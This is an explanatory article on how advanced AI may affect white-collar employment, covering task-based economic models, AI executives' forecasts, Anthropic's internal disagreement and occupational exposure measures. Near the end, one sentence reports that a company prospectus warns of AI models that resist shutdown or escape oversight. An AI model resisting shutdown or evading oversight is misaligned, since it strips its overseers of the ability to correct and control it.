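# Advanced AI and white-collar jobs: the evidence, the forecasts and the warnings of AI lab leaders

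## Jobs, tasks and automation

White-collar work, also called knowledge work, is the office, professional, managerial and sales work that people do mainly with information rather than by hand. Computers have taken over parts of it since the 1950s, including accounting and loan processing. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT (released in November 2022), can do a much wider range of it, including drafting and summarizing text, analyzing figures and writing software. Economists, AI companies and governments disagree about how much of this work AI will take over, how fast, and what will happen to the people who now do it.

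Most US workers belong to this group. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) classes twelve of the government's 22 major occupational groups as "cognitive occupations", from management, law and computing to sales and office support, and puts them at 62.4% of US employment in 2025. The paper comes from Anthropic, which sells its AI model Claude to businesses, but the figure closely matches public data. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) puts management, professional and related occupations at 43.8% of employment in 2024 and sales and office occupations at 18.5%, or 62.3% together. Total employment in 2025 was 163.5 million, according to BLS, so the twelve groups hold about 102 million people.

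That broad definition includes nurses, schoolteachers and shop cashiers, who do much of their work on their feet. The clerical core is far smaller. BLS's *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* lists office and administrative support at 11.4% of total employment.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Few technologies replace a whole job at once. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because demand for their service fell, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. In other occupations, machines took over only some of the work. Economists therefore treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask how a technology affects each one.

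*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (2026), by the economist Alex Imas and a co-author, uses the example of a project manager, who generates and outlines ideas, collects the team's feedback, puts together presentations, and does rote work such as approving time sheets. AI can do much of the rote work in the manager's place, which is automation. It can also help the manager make presentations faster or better, which is augmentation. The manager still comes up with the ideas and talks with the team as before.

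A firm may have AI review one contract and a lawyer review the next, so Korinek and colleagues separate a task, such as reviewing contracts, from an instance of it, such as one contract review. In their model, automation and augmentation both lower the cost of an instance, but they differ in who receives the money. When AI automates an instance, the whole wage for it passes from labor to the owners of the machines, however small the saving. If a contract review costs $100 in a lawyer's time and software does it for $95, the economy gains $5 and lawyers lose $100 of work.

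Many studies score occupations by exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. These scores do not show whether an occupation will grow or shrink, which depends largely on customer demand.

### Productivity, prices and the number of jobs

Suppose AI lets each project manager run 50% more projects. The firm needs fewer managers if its clients keep buying the same number of projects, but more if lower prices increase that number by more than 50%.

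Bessen derives the rule from a short model. Let output per worker rise by a factor A. In a competitive market with unchanged wages, the price falls in proportion, to 1/A of its old level. Sales then rise according to the demand elasticity, e: the percentage by which sales of a product rise when its price falls by one percent. If e stays the same all the way down, sales grow by a factor of A^e. Dividing sales by output per worker gives the number of workers, so employment changes by a factor of A^e / A, or A^(e−1). For A = 1.5 the results are:

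| Demand elasticity (e) | Price | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −33% | +22% | −18% |
| 1 | −33% | +50% | no change |
| 2 | −33% | +125% | +50% |

The effect on employment depends on whether the elasticity of demand is above or below one. Imas gives the extreme case of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day and customers still want only ten a day in total, nine workers lose their jobs.

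The "Jevons paradox" depends on an elasticity above one. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would raise coal consumption because cheaper power would find new uses. Optimists about AI apply the same argument to labor. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) sets two conditions for doing so: demand for the occupation's bundle of tasks must respond strongly to price, and technology must be a poor substitute for the people who do the work.

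Bessen's formula assumes that the technology makes workers more productive and that production still needs them. If AI does the entire job, extra demand for the product creates no demand for workers. Bessen expected automation to remain mostly partial for ten or twenty years because the AI of the time failed at many things people do. That judgment predates today's language models and needs checking against them.

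The formula also holds only if firms pass their savings on to customers through lower prices. A firm with few competitors can keep its prices up and take the savings as profit. If it does, it sells little more than before and needs fewer workers.

Elasticity also changes over long periods. In the early nineteenth century, Bessen writes in VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, the average adult owned one set of clothes, so people bought much more cloth as it became cheaper. Output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold over that century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. By the middle of the twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes. Bessen's rough estimates show the elasticity of demand falling from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and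 from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. US mills making broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of the later losses.

These estimates cover goods, and Bessen offers none for legal advice, accounting or software. He calls the response of demand to AI an empirical question. One office example suggests that demand may rise, since employment of paralegals grew as law firms adopted software that searches documents for evidence.

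The cloth model is also hard to apply to office work because it describes one industry that is small relative to the rest of the economy. AI could raise productivity across occupations that employ more than 60% of workers, which would also change wages and incomes. Korinek and colleagues model the whole economy and set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5. At that value, even pure augmentation pushes people out of cognitive occupations, because extra demand absorbs only about half of the labor that AI saves. They note that published estimates range from below one to above one, so the direction of this effect depends on a value that other economists could reasonably set differently.

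### New tasks, bottlenecks and expertise

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed list of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, let the list change. In their framework, technology displaces labor when machines take over people's tasks and reinstates it when innovation creates tasks at which people have the advantage, and new tasks always raise the demand for labor. Automation that saves very little, which they call "so-so" automation, can lower that demand because people lose tasks and the economy gains too little to create much demand elsewhere. They attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues credit them with an estimate of about one new task for every two that machines took over.

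New work also tends to pay well. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which summarizes research by Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, attributes the higher pay to scarcity, as few people yet have the expertise that a new task requires. Economists have trouble detecting new work early, however. A 2026 review from Brookings, a Washington research institute, points out that studies of AI and employment follow existing occupations. They can record a loss in an old occupation well before anyone has a category for the new one.

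The tasks that people keep may also become more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on a model that the economist Michael Kremer named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole product.

If the project manager spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks, and the quality of each is 1, output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over the rote work, the manager can spend 13⅓ hours on each of the other three tasks. If quality rises in proportion to time, each of those tasks reaches 1.33, and output becomes 1.33³, or about 2.37, times the quality of the AI's work. Output therefore rises as long as the AI does the rote work more than about 42% as well as the manager did. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism, and it can raise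 a worker's pay. A forecast that simply adds up the automated tasks will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

The size of the gain in this example depends heavily on the assumption about time. A manager with a third more hours for thinking will not necessarily have ideas that are a third better. The protection also lasts only while at least one task still needs a person. Imas imagines a firm that must spend $10 million to automate a task. The firm saves the worker's whole wage if this is the last task, but has to keep paying the worker if nineteen others remain. The incentive to automate therefore grows as the human part of the job shrinks, and jobs with few tasks are in more danger than their exposure suggests. For this reason, Imas worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants. A reader of the essay extended the argument, suggesting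 that workers in O-ring jobs may become more and more valuable until firms suddenly no longer need them.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a 2026 theoretical paper on AI automation, finds that the gains depend on both the share of tasks AI can do and how those tasks are arranged in a workflow.

Accounting shows how a job's tasks can stay bundled together. In 2013, the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* counters that 1.6 million are in work, according to official figures, and that their number is projected to grow by 5% through 2034, while the government expects the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6%. It attributes the difference to the fact that an accountant applies tax law to a particular client, signs the audit and carries the legal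 risk, whereas a clerk's recording and reconciling are easy to separate. Projections are weak evidence, but past records show that clerks' pay, surprisingly, rose as their numbers fell.

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains this by the kind of tasks that computers removed. Computers took over the simpler bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with problems that call for training, so fewer people could do the job and pay rose. For stock and inventory clerks, computers took over harder tasks, such as checking prices and records, and left counting and stocking. Almost anyone can do those, so more people could enter the occupation and pay fell.

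| US occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pattern holds across the 303 occupations in their data. Autor and Thompson rated the expertise each task requires by how rare and specialized the words in its official description are, then compared the tasks of 1977 with those of 2018. When an occupation's average expertise rose, its pay tended to rise and its employment tended to fall. The number of tasks had a separate effect on employment, which grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them.

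They assume a demand elasticity above one, and they concede that clerks' jobs may have declined because productivity grew faster than demand for bookkeeping, as happened with cloth. That would explain the lost jobs, but it would not so easily explain a 39% rise in pay. The practical consequence for AI is that the same tool can help experienced workers and shut out beginners in one occupation, while opening another to newcomers at lower wages.

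### Layoffs, unfilled posts and lower pay

When an occupation needs less labor, employers may lay off workers, stop hiring or cut pay. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, employers first leave posts vacant when people quit, and lay off workers only if that isn't enough. At the model's normal quit rate for cognitive workers, 0.63% a month, employers could cut these occupations by about 7% a year without layoffs, although people quit less often when other jobs are hard to find. Fewer jobs are lost if wages fall quickly.

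Automation can hurt workers even without layoffs. Freund and Mann (2025) project that as language models spread through exposed occupations, such as office and administrative work, people who specialize in processing information will leave and earn less, while those who are good with customers and at coordination will stay and earn more. An average for the whole occupation could hide both the losses and the gains.

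Employers' accounts suggest that avoided hiring deserves particular attention. *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a review by Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that human resources executives see the effects of AI more in merged roles and avoided hiring. Layoff counts miss jobs that firms leave unfilled. Payroll records show the smaller headcount, but not whether the firm dismissed people or stopped recruiting. Household surveys generally classify unemployed people by their last job, so they assign no occupation to a graduate who has never worked. They also count a clerk who keeps the job at lower pay as employed.

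## What AI lab leaders have said about office jobs

The most widely quoted forecast about office jobs comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Heads of other AI companies have since shortened that timetable, softened the warning or rejected it, and Amodei has reworded it several times. These executives see new models before the public does, which is a reason to listen to them. But they also sell the models or the chips behind them, and knowing what a model can do is of little help in predicting how many office workers companies will employ.

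### The warnings of 2025

In the interview, published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, Amodei urged AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" the possible loss of jobs in technology, finance, law and consulting. He and others feared that firms would stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally give existing jobs to AI agents, programs that carry out work on their own. Anthropic's research at the time showed people using AI mainly to help with their work, but Amodei expected companies to move toward automating it in "as little as a couple of years or less". He thought it very possible that cancer would be cured, the budget balanced and the economy growing 10% a year while a fifth of people were out of work. The interview includes no calculation behind the 50% or the 10–20%.

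Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and its rivals would probably have an AI that year that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer", and that it would eventually reduce the need for people to write code. Meta announced a 5% cut in its workforce soon afterwards, but the timing alone does not show that AI was the reason.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave milder warnings than Amodei from the start. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI can rival someone with a PhD*, Fore (2025) reports that in June 2025 Altman said AI could do the tasks of an entry-level employee, and soon afterwards that it could solve problems he would expect "an expert PhD" to solve. "A lot of jobs will go away," he said on his brother's podcast, without saying how many or when. He added that many others would change dramatically and that people had always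 been good at finding new things to do. He expected future jobs to sound "sillier and sillier" to people today.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, although he too expected AI to change everyone's job.

### Shorter deadlines in early 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes its central forecast that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" within one to five years. This is firmer than the 2025 version, which Axios had paraphrased with "could", but also weaker in that a disrupted job may survive. Fortune (2026) nevertheless described it as a prediction that half of these jobs will disappear.

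In the essay, Amodei also says he expects AI to differ from earlier machines because it is a "general labor substitute for humans", as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. A bookkeeper replaced by a bookkeeping program can look for other office work, but has far fewer options if AI can do that work too. Amodei expects AI to displace lower-skilled workers first and then more skilled ones, possibly leaving a lasting underclass who are unemployed or very poorly paid. He accepts that earlier technologies eventually raised employment as demand grew, but writes that he "would bet pretty strongly against" this happening again with AI.

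An obvious objection is that firms may be slow to adopt AI, and a capable model doesn't affect employment until they use it. In the same essay, Amodei says AI may be more capable than everyone within one or two years, but he allows up to five for it to disrupt entry-level work. According to Ojha's summary in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei answers that gradual adoption delays the effects, but that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. Where established firms hesitate, he expects startups to help them adopt it or to replace them with companies that need far fewer people. If they are replaced, their office workers could lose their jobs even if the firms never automated anything. It is unclear whether, even with better models, new firms could win clients that quickly in law, audit or banking, where reputation and licenses matter.

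Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared a stage with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month and made a much more limited claim. He expected 2026 to bring the first effects on junior jobs and internships. In February Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest deadline. He told the Financial Times that within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest, AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers.

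### Altman retreats and Amodei wavers

On May 5, 2026, Amodei appeared with JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon at an Anthropic financial services event in New York. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his tone was noticeably different from the previous year's warnings. Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". He drew on the Jevons argument that lower costs can create enough new demand to keep people in work. Almost immediately, he added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that the strain could cause "this big disruption". He said companies can use AI to do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or to do more with the same resources, which takes creativity.

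Three weeks later Altman went further, telling a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong about this". Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's technical predictions since 2022 had been "roughly right" but its social and economic ones "pretty wrong", because he had underrated the human part of many jobs. As evidence, he said he had let an AI answer his email and Slack messages, with a note that it was "Sam's AI", but had gone back to writing some of the replies himself because people care about dealing with a person.

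That is weak support for a forecast about the whole labor market. People who write to the head of OpenAI are unusually interested in hearing from him personally, while a customer disputing a bank charge may care only about the refund. Altman cited no employment figures. He mainly withdrew his view about timing, and said that the risk he had once described "still may" come about.

In the same week, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference on AI ethics that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* describes the two companies as rival camps. Altman encouraged that reading in Sydney by referring to companies "in our space" that talk of a jobs apocalypse.

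Amodei became more pessimistic again in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes of "a decent possibility" that AI causes significant and enduring job loss whatever companies and governments do, and suggests that this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He adds in a footnote that the pace of AI may overwhelm both the Jevons effect and comparative advantage, the principle that people can still earn a living at what they do relatively best even when someone else does everything better. The essay is more cautious than the 2025 interview in that it gives no percentage or date for the job losses. Its main new claim is that the losses may be permanent, which could require long-term income support rather than the unemployment benefits suited to a wave of layoffs that passes in two years.

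*Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported on November 25 that Amodei saw a risk of AI replacing growing numbers of entry-level office workers. In December, he said the risk to employment could limit how quickly the United States deploys AI, though he opposed a pause by the US industry alone, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*.

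### What would confirm or refute the forecasts

These statements include predictions about what AI will be able to do and predictions about how many people will have jobs. Suleyman's deadline is about tasks. Even if AI meets it, a law firm could employ as many lawyers as before if clients bought more legal work or if each case still had a part only a lawyer could do. Zuckerberg's prediction of an AI engineer is also about capability, with a reduced need for people as a later consequence. Altman moved from talking about tasks to talking about jobs within a few weeks in June 2025.

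| Speaker | Date | Prediction | Concerns | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | January 2025 | AI works as a mid-level engineer | Capability | 2025 |
| Amodei | May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs go; unemployment reaches 10–20% | Jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Altman | June 2025 | Many jobs go, many change | Jobs | None given |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI disrupts half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Unclear | January 2027 to January 2031 |
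| Suleyman | February 2026 | AI automates most computer-based tasks | Tasks | February to August 2027 |
| Olah | May 2026 | AI may displace labor at very large scale | Jobs | None given |
| Amodei | June 2026 | Significant, enduring job loss is possible | Jobs | None given |

Only Amodei's forecast of May 2025 gives both a number and a date for job losses, so it is the one worth testing. He repeated it in January 2026 with the same interval of one to five years, which moved the end of the window back by eight months. Counting five years from November 2026 would move it to late 2031. A fair test has to use the original end date, May 2030.

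US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg. About 163.5 million people had jobs in 2025, so at that rate the labor force, which counts people with jobs and people looking for one, is about 170.7 million. Holding it constant gives these numbers:

| Unemployment rate | People out of work | Increase over 4.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 7.2 million | – |
| 10% | 17.1 million | 9.9 million |
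| 20% | 34.1 million | 27.0 million |

US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, after the financial crisis, and went above 14% in April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. It has not reached 20% since the Great Depression. For the rate to rise from its June 2026 level to 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 210,000 a month for 47 months. To reach 20%, it would have to grow by about 570,000 a month.

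The forecast's upper figure of 20% unemployment is hard to reconcile with the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. If everyone who lost one of those jobs became unemployed, an extra 9.9 million unemployed would mean there were 19.8 million entry-level jobs to begin with, a plausible fifth or so of the 102 million jobs in cognitive occupations. An extra 27 million would mean 54 million entry-level jobs, more than half of the total, which is too many to count as entry-level. Unemployment of 20% would therefore also require heavy losses among experienced staff, or a recession in which people who have lost their pay stop spending and others lose their jobs as a result.

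Entry-level jobs are harder to count because Amodei never defined them. A reasonable test would be whether the share of people in their early twenties employed in cognitive occupations halves between May 2025 and May 2030. This would capture the effect of posts that firms never fill, which the unemployment rate partly misses because official statistics don't count a graduate who stops looking for work and returns to university as unemployed.

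Unemployment of 5% in 2030 would not strictly contradict the 2025 forecast, which concerned what "could" happen and came without a probability. It would show either that the danger was smaller than Amodei suggested in the interview or that his warning had worked. He told Axios that he was speaking out so that governments and companies would prepare, and successful preparation would make his numbers wrong. The warning could also raise unemployment, because an employer who believes it may freeze junior hiring before any AI can do the work. Axios reported that it asks its managers to explain why AI won't do a job before they may fill it.

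The period the forecast covers began only about half a year ago. Unemployment was 4.2% in the second month, which rules out the fastest version of the forecast but is little evidence about 2028 or 2029. Altman's retraction is based on the same short record.

### Ten times the work

Amodei's remark about the remaining 10% is reassuring only if demand for the work grows as much as each worker's output. If an analyst spends 40 hours on a report and AI takes over 90% of the work, the analyst needs four hours for the rest and can finish ten reports in the time that one used to take. The firm then keeps all its analysts only if clients want ten times as many reports. If they want five times as many, the firm grows fivefold but needs only half of its analysts.

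In Bessen's formula, the same condition is that the price elasticity of demand is at least 1. If it is 0.5, a 90% fall in the price raises sales to only 3.2 times their old level, and employment falls by 68%.

The price will fall less if AI is expensive to run or firms keep some of the saving as profit. If it falls to a fifth of its old level instead of a tenth, customers must still buy ten times as much to keep everyone employed, so the elasticity needed rises from 1 to about 1.4.

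The time saved may also be smaller than 90%. At the same event Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole can become. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If p is 0.9 and the AI needs no attention, the job becomes 10 times faster. If checking and correcting the AI takes a tenth of the time that the work used to take, s is 10 and the job becomes only about 5.3 times faster. Demand then has to grow roughly fivefold to keep the same number of jobs. The need to check the AI's work therefore protects jobs, but as the AI becomes more reliable, demand has to grow more to keep them.

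Markets have grown this much before, as the one for cotton cloth did, but over decades. Some office work may have a lot of unmet demand, such as software for small firms or legal advice for people who can't afford a lawyer. Demand for payroll runs or annual audits seems less likely to grow tenfold. Amodei's qualification about speed matters because someone who loses their job in the second year won't be helped by a market that takes twenty years to grow tenfold.

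The 90/10 remark also leaves out who does the remaining tenth of the work. In a law firm, that tenth may consist of advising clients and taking responsibility, which partners do, while AI takes over work that includes the document review first-year associates used to do. The firm's total employment could hold up while junior posts disappear, so the 90/10 remark and the warning about entry-level jobs can both be true.

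### The dispute inside Anthropic

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay on X that contradicted much of what his chief executive had led people to expect. Drawing on 18 months of the company's research, he wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest level in decades. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now".

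McCrory's explanation, as Lichtenberg reports it, is that AI's abilities remain "stubbornly jagged", meaning it is strong at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. He found no job in the US government's catalog of occupations in which Claude handles every task. Complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors, and people who know their field get better results from it and recover better when it fails. McCrory concludes that AI mainly makes skilled people more productive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as a "general labor substitute".

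The finding that no job is fully covered is weaker evidence than it may appear. Employers can cut staff without automating any job completely, as the analysts' firm shows. Claude usage data describe only one company's customers and cannot show how many people those customers decided not to hire. His comparison of unemployment rates also leaves out graduates who have never worked, who are among the people Amodei is most worried about.

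McCrory acknowledges that hiring of young workers in roles highly exposed to AI has weakened, and that government projections show slower growth through 2034 for technical writers, data entry workers and customer support staff. He also accepts that standard economic models allow for a far more abrupt change if AI begins to automate innovation itself, though he does not expect this soon.

McCrory's data weaken the idea that AI's substitution for workers was already well under way in 2026. Lichtenberg concludes that they undermine the size and timing of Amodei's original scenario, but this goes a little too far on the timing. McCrory's prediction runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030, so both could turn out to be correct. For that to happen, unemployment would have to climb from about 4% to 10% in less than three years, or by nearly 300,000 people a month. McCrory and Amodei disagree more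 deeply about the technology. McCrory treats the gaps in AI's abilities as persistent, while Amodei expects developers to close them.

### Do the warnings sell the product?

The oldest complaint about Amodei's forecast is that it works as advertising. When a company warns that its software could replace half of all junior lawyers, it also tells law firms that the software can do those lawyers' work. Axios pointed out in 2025 that Amodei gave his interview after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's latest models.

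ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre*, a commentary from February 2026, uses market figures to explain how warnings about white-collar jobs could help Anthropic attract investors. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, or 27 times its annual revenue rate, and was aiming for revenue of $55 billion in 2027. That would be almost 9% of the expected market for AI software, which Anthropic would have to win from Microsoft, Alphabet and others, but only 0.7% of the $7.4 trillion that the world may spend on professional services. An investor who believes that AI can replace professionals, and not merely supply them with software, will therefore see far more room for growth and may pay more for the shares. ION Analytics argues that this belief matters more to what investors will pay than whether Claude can yet do the work.

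In 2025, Amodei responded to the charge of hype by saying that skeptics should ask themselves, "what if they're right?" That question is a reason to prepare, but it isn't evidence that he is right. He made a stronger point in January, when he observed that the "trillions of dollars per year" at stake give industry leaders a reason to play down the risks. He has also called for taxes on AI companies, including his own. In June he rejected the idea that AI needs "better marketing" and wrote that people worry because the risks are real. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), published the same month, states that "We are not seeking job displacement". Amodei adds that the company tries to help customers do more with their existing staff instead of only cutting costs, but he gives no figures for how often they do so, and the customers make that decision.

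Frightening the public can also harm an AI company. Gizmodo, citing a CNBC report, wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic would list public hostility to AI among the key risks to investors. Supporting a tax, by contrast, costs a company nothing until a legislature passes one. These facts don't settle the motive for the warnings, but they show that the warnings could both help and harm the business, so advertising alone doesn't fully explain them.

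A newer, opposite complaint is that AI leaders began to reassure people because they were about to sell shares to them. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, cites Business Insider for the view that Amodei, Altman and others began to emphasize productivity and shared gains as their companies prepared to go public. Lichtenberg had raised a similar doubt in May, about whether Amodei had learned something from the evidence or whether talk of a "bloodbath" had become too damaging for a company in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

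The timing of Altman's remarks fits both explanations, so it doesn't help decide between them. He spoke in Sydney on May 26, the week after Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing a confidential filing for a share sale, possibly at a valuation of $1 trillion. By then, three and a half years had also passed since the release of ChatGPT without mass unemployment, which is consistent with the reason he gave.

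The timing of Amodei's statements fits poorly with the idea that he softened his warnings about jobs to calm investors. He made the softer remark on May 5. On June 1 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus for investors, and days later he published the essay on lasting job loss. In September, with the share sale approaching, he told CBS News (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI and that "we need to slow down". The same month Anthropic published job scenarios for 2030, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) took its headline from one of them.

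The leaders' tone may depend more on the setting than on the date. Amodei spoke of expanding work at a press briefing on financial services, with the head of JPMorgan Chase beside him, but wrote of lasting loss of work in an essay on public policy. Altman described his change of mind at a bank's conference, and Olah gave his warning at the Vatican. There are too few statements to show that the setting shaped the tone, but the pattern is a reason to consider the occasion when reading each one.

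Commentators disagree about how candidly Anthropic's public prospectus of October 2026 describes the risks of AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts more than 90 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and calls the document unusually candid. The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors.

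The length of a risk section is a poor measure of candor, because companies have to disclose risks when they go public and a long list helps to protect them if shareholders later sue. The warnings that attracted attention also concern models that resist shutdown or escape oversight, so they are little evidence of whether Anthropic was frank with investors about office jobs.

Neither a speaker's commercial interest nor their sincerity settles whether a forecast is right. But because these speakers have a conflict of interest, their numbers deserve little weight on their authority alone. This applies particularly to the 50% and 10–20% figures, which Amodei gave in a 2025 interview without explaining how he derived them.

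## Which occupations are most exposed

Amodei named technology, finance, law and consulting as fields at risk, but he did not rank occupations. Economists rank them with exposure scores, most of which describe what AI could do in principle. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines this kind of score with records of what people already use AI for, and calls the result "observed exposure". Massenkoff and McCrory work for Anthropic, and the records cover only the use of Claude.

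### The scores from 2023

Observed exposure builds on *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, scored the tasks in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time needed without lowering the quality, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, for example to look up information or process images, and 0 otherwise.

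A task can score 1 even if AI cannot do it unaided. If AI lets a lawyer draft a contract in two hours instead of four, the task counts as fully exposed, though the lawyer still has two hours of work to do. A chart in Massenkoff and McCrory's paper nevertheless describes feasible tasks as ones that language models "could theoretically perform".

Later studies generally use the scores from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that GPT-4 rated the tasks without evidence about workplaces and did not have to give reasons. They say GPT-4's score of 48% for general pediatricians may be too high.

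Even so, the scores are a good guide to what people use Claude for. Tasks with a score of 1 account for 68% of Claude use, according to Massenkoff and McCrory. Tasks with a score of 0 account for only 3%, although they make up about 44% of all tasks, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*.

### How observed exposure works

Massenkoff and McCrory took samples of Claude traffic from August and November 2025. They included work-related conversations and requests through the API, the connection that companies use to build Claude into their own software. The calculation, which Mouchel and colleagues set out as a formula, has four steps:

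1. Keep a task only if it appears at least 100 times in the traffic, or about 0.0025% of the total.
2. Drop it if its 2023 score is below 0.5.
3. Give each remaining task a score of 0.5 + 0.5 × the automated share of its use. A task for which people use Claude only as a helper gets 0.5, and one that they hand over completely gets 1.
4. Average the task scores over the occupation, weighted by the share of working time that each task takes. Claude itself estimated these shares.

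Take an invented insurance claims coordinator with four tasks:

| Task | Share of time | 2023 score | Claude uses | Automated share | Task score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter details from claim forms | 30% | 1 | 5,000 | 100% | 1 | 30 points |
| Write letters to customers | 25% | 1 | 2,000 | 20% | 0.6 | 15 points |
| Check claims against company records | 25% | 0.5 | 60 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
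| Inspect damaged property | 20% | 0 | 150 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The coordinator's observed exposure is 45%, while a time-weighted average of the 2023 scores would be 67.5%. Checking claims adds nothing to the observed figure because it appears too rarely. Inspecting property adds nothing because GPT-4 rated it infeasible in 2023, even though some people now ask Claude for help with it.

The coordinator's score is sensitive to the measure's rules. Forty more uses of Claude for checking claims, in a sample of millions, would lift that task over the threshold and raise the score from 45% to about 64%. The half weight for assistance is also a judgment call, and the score would be 35% with no weight and 55% with full weight. Massenkoff and McCrory tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. That supports using the measure to rank jobs by exposure, but not to say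 that a particular job is 45% exposed.

The percentages also don't show what fraction of a task Claude handles, because the formula doesn't count how often people do the task without Claude. In Korinek and colleagues' terms, it covers tasks, not instances. If a few thousand people automate their data entry with Claude and a hundred thousand others do theirs manually, data entry still gets the full score. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* nevertheless interprets a task's score as the fraction of it that Claude was handling in late 2025.

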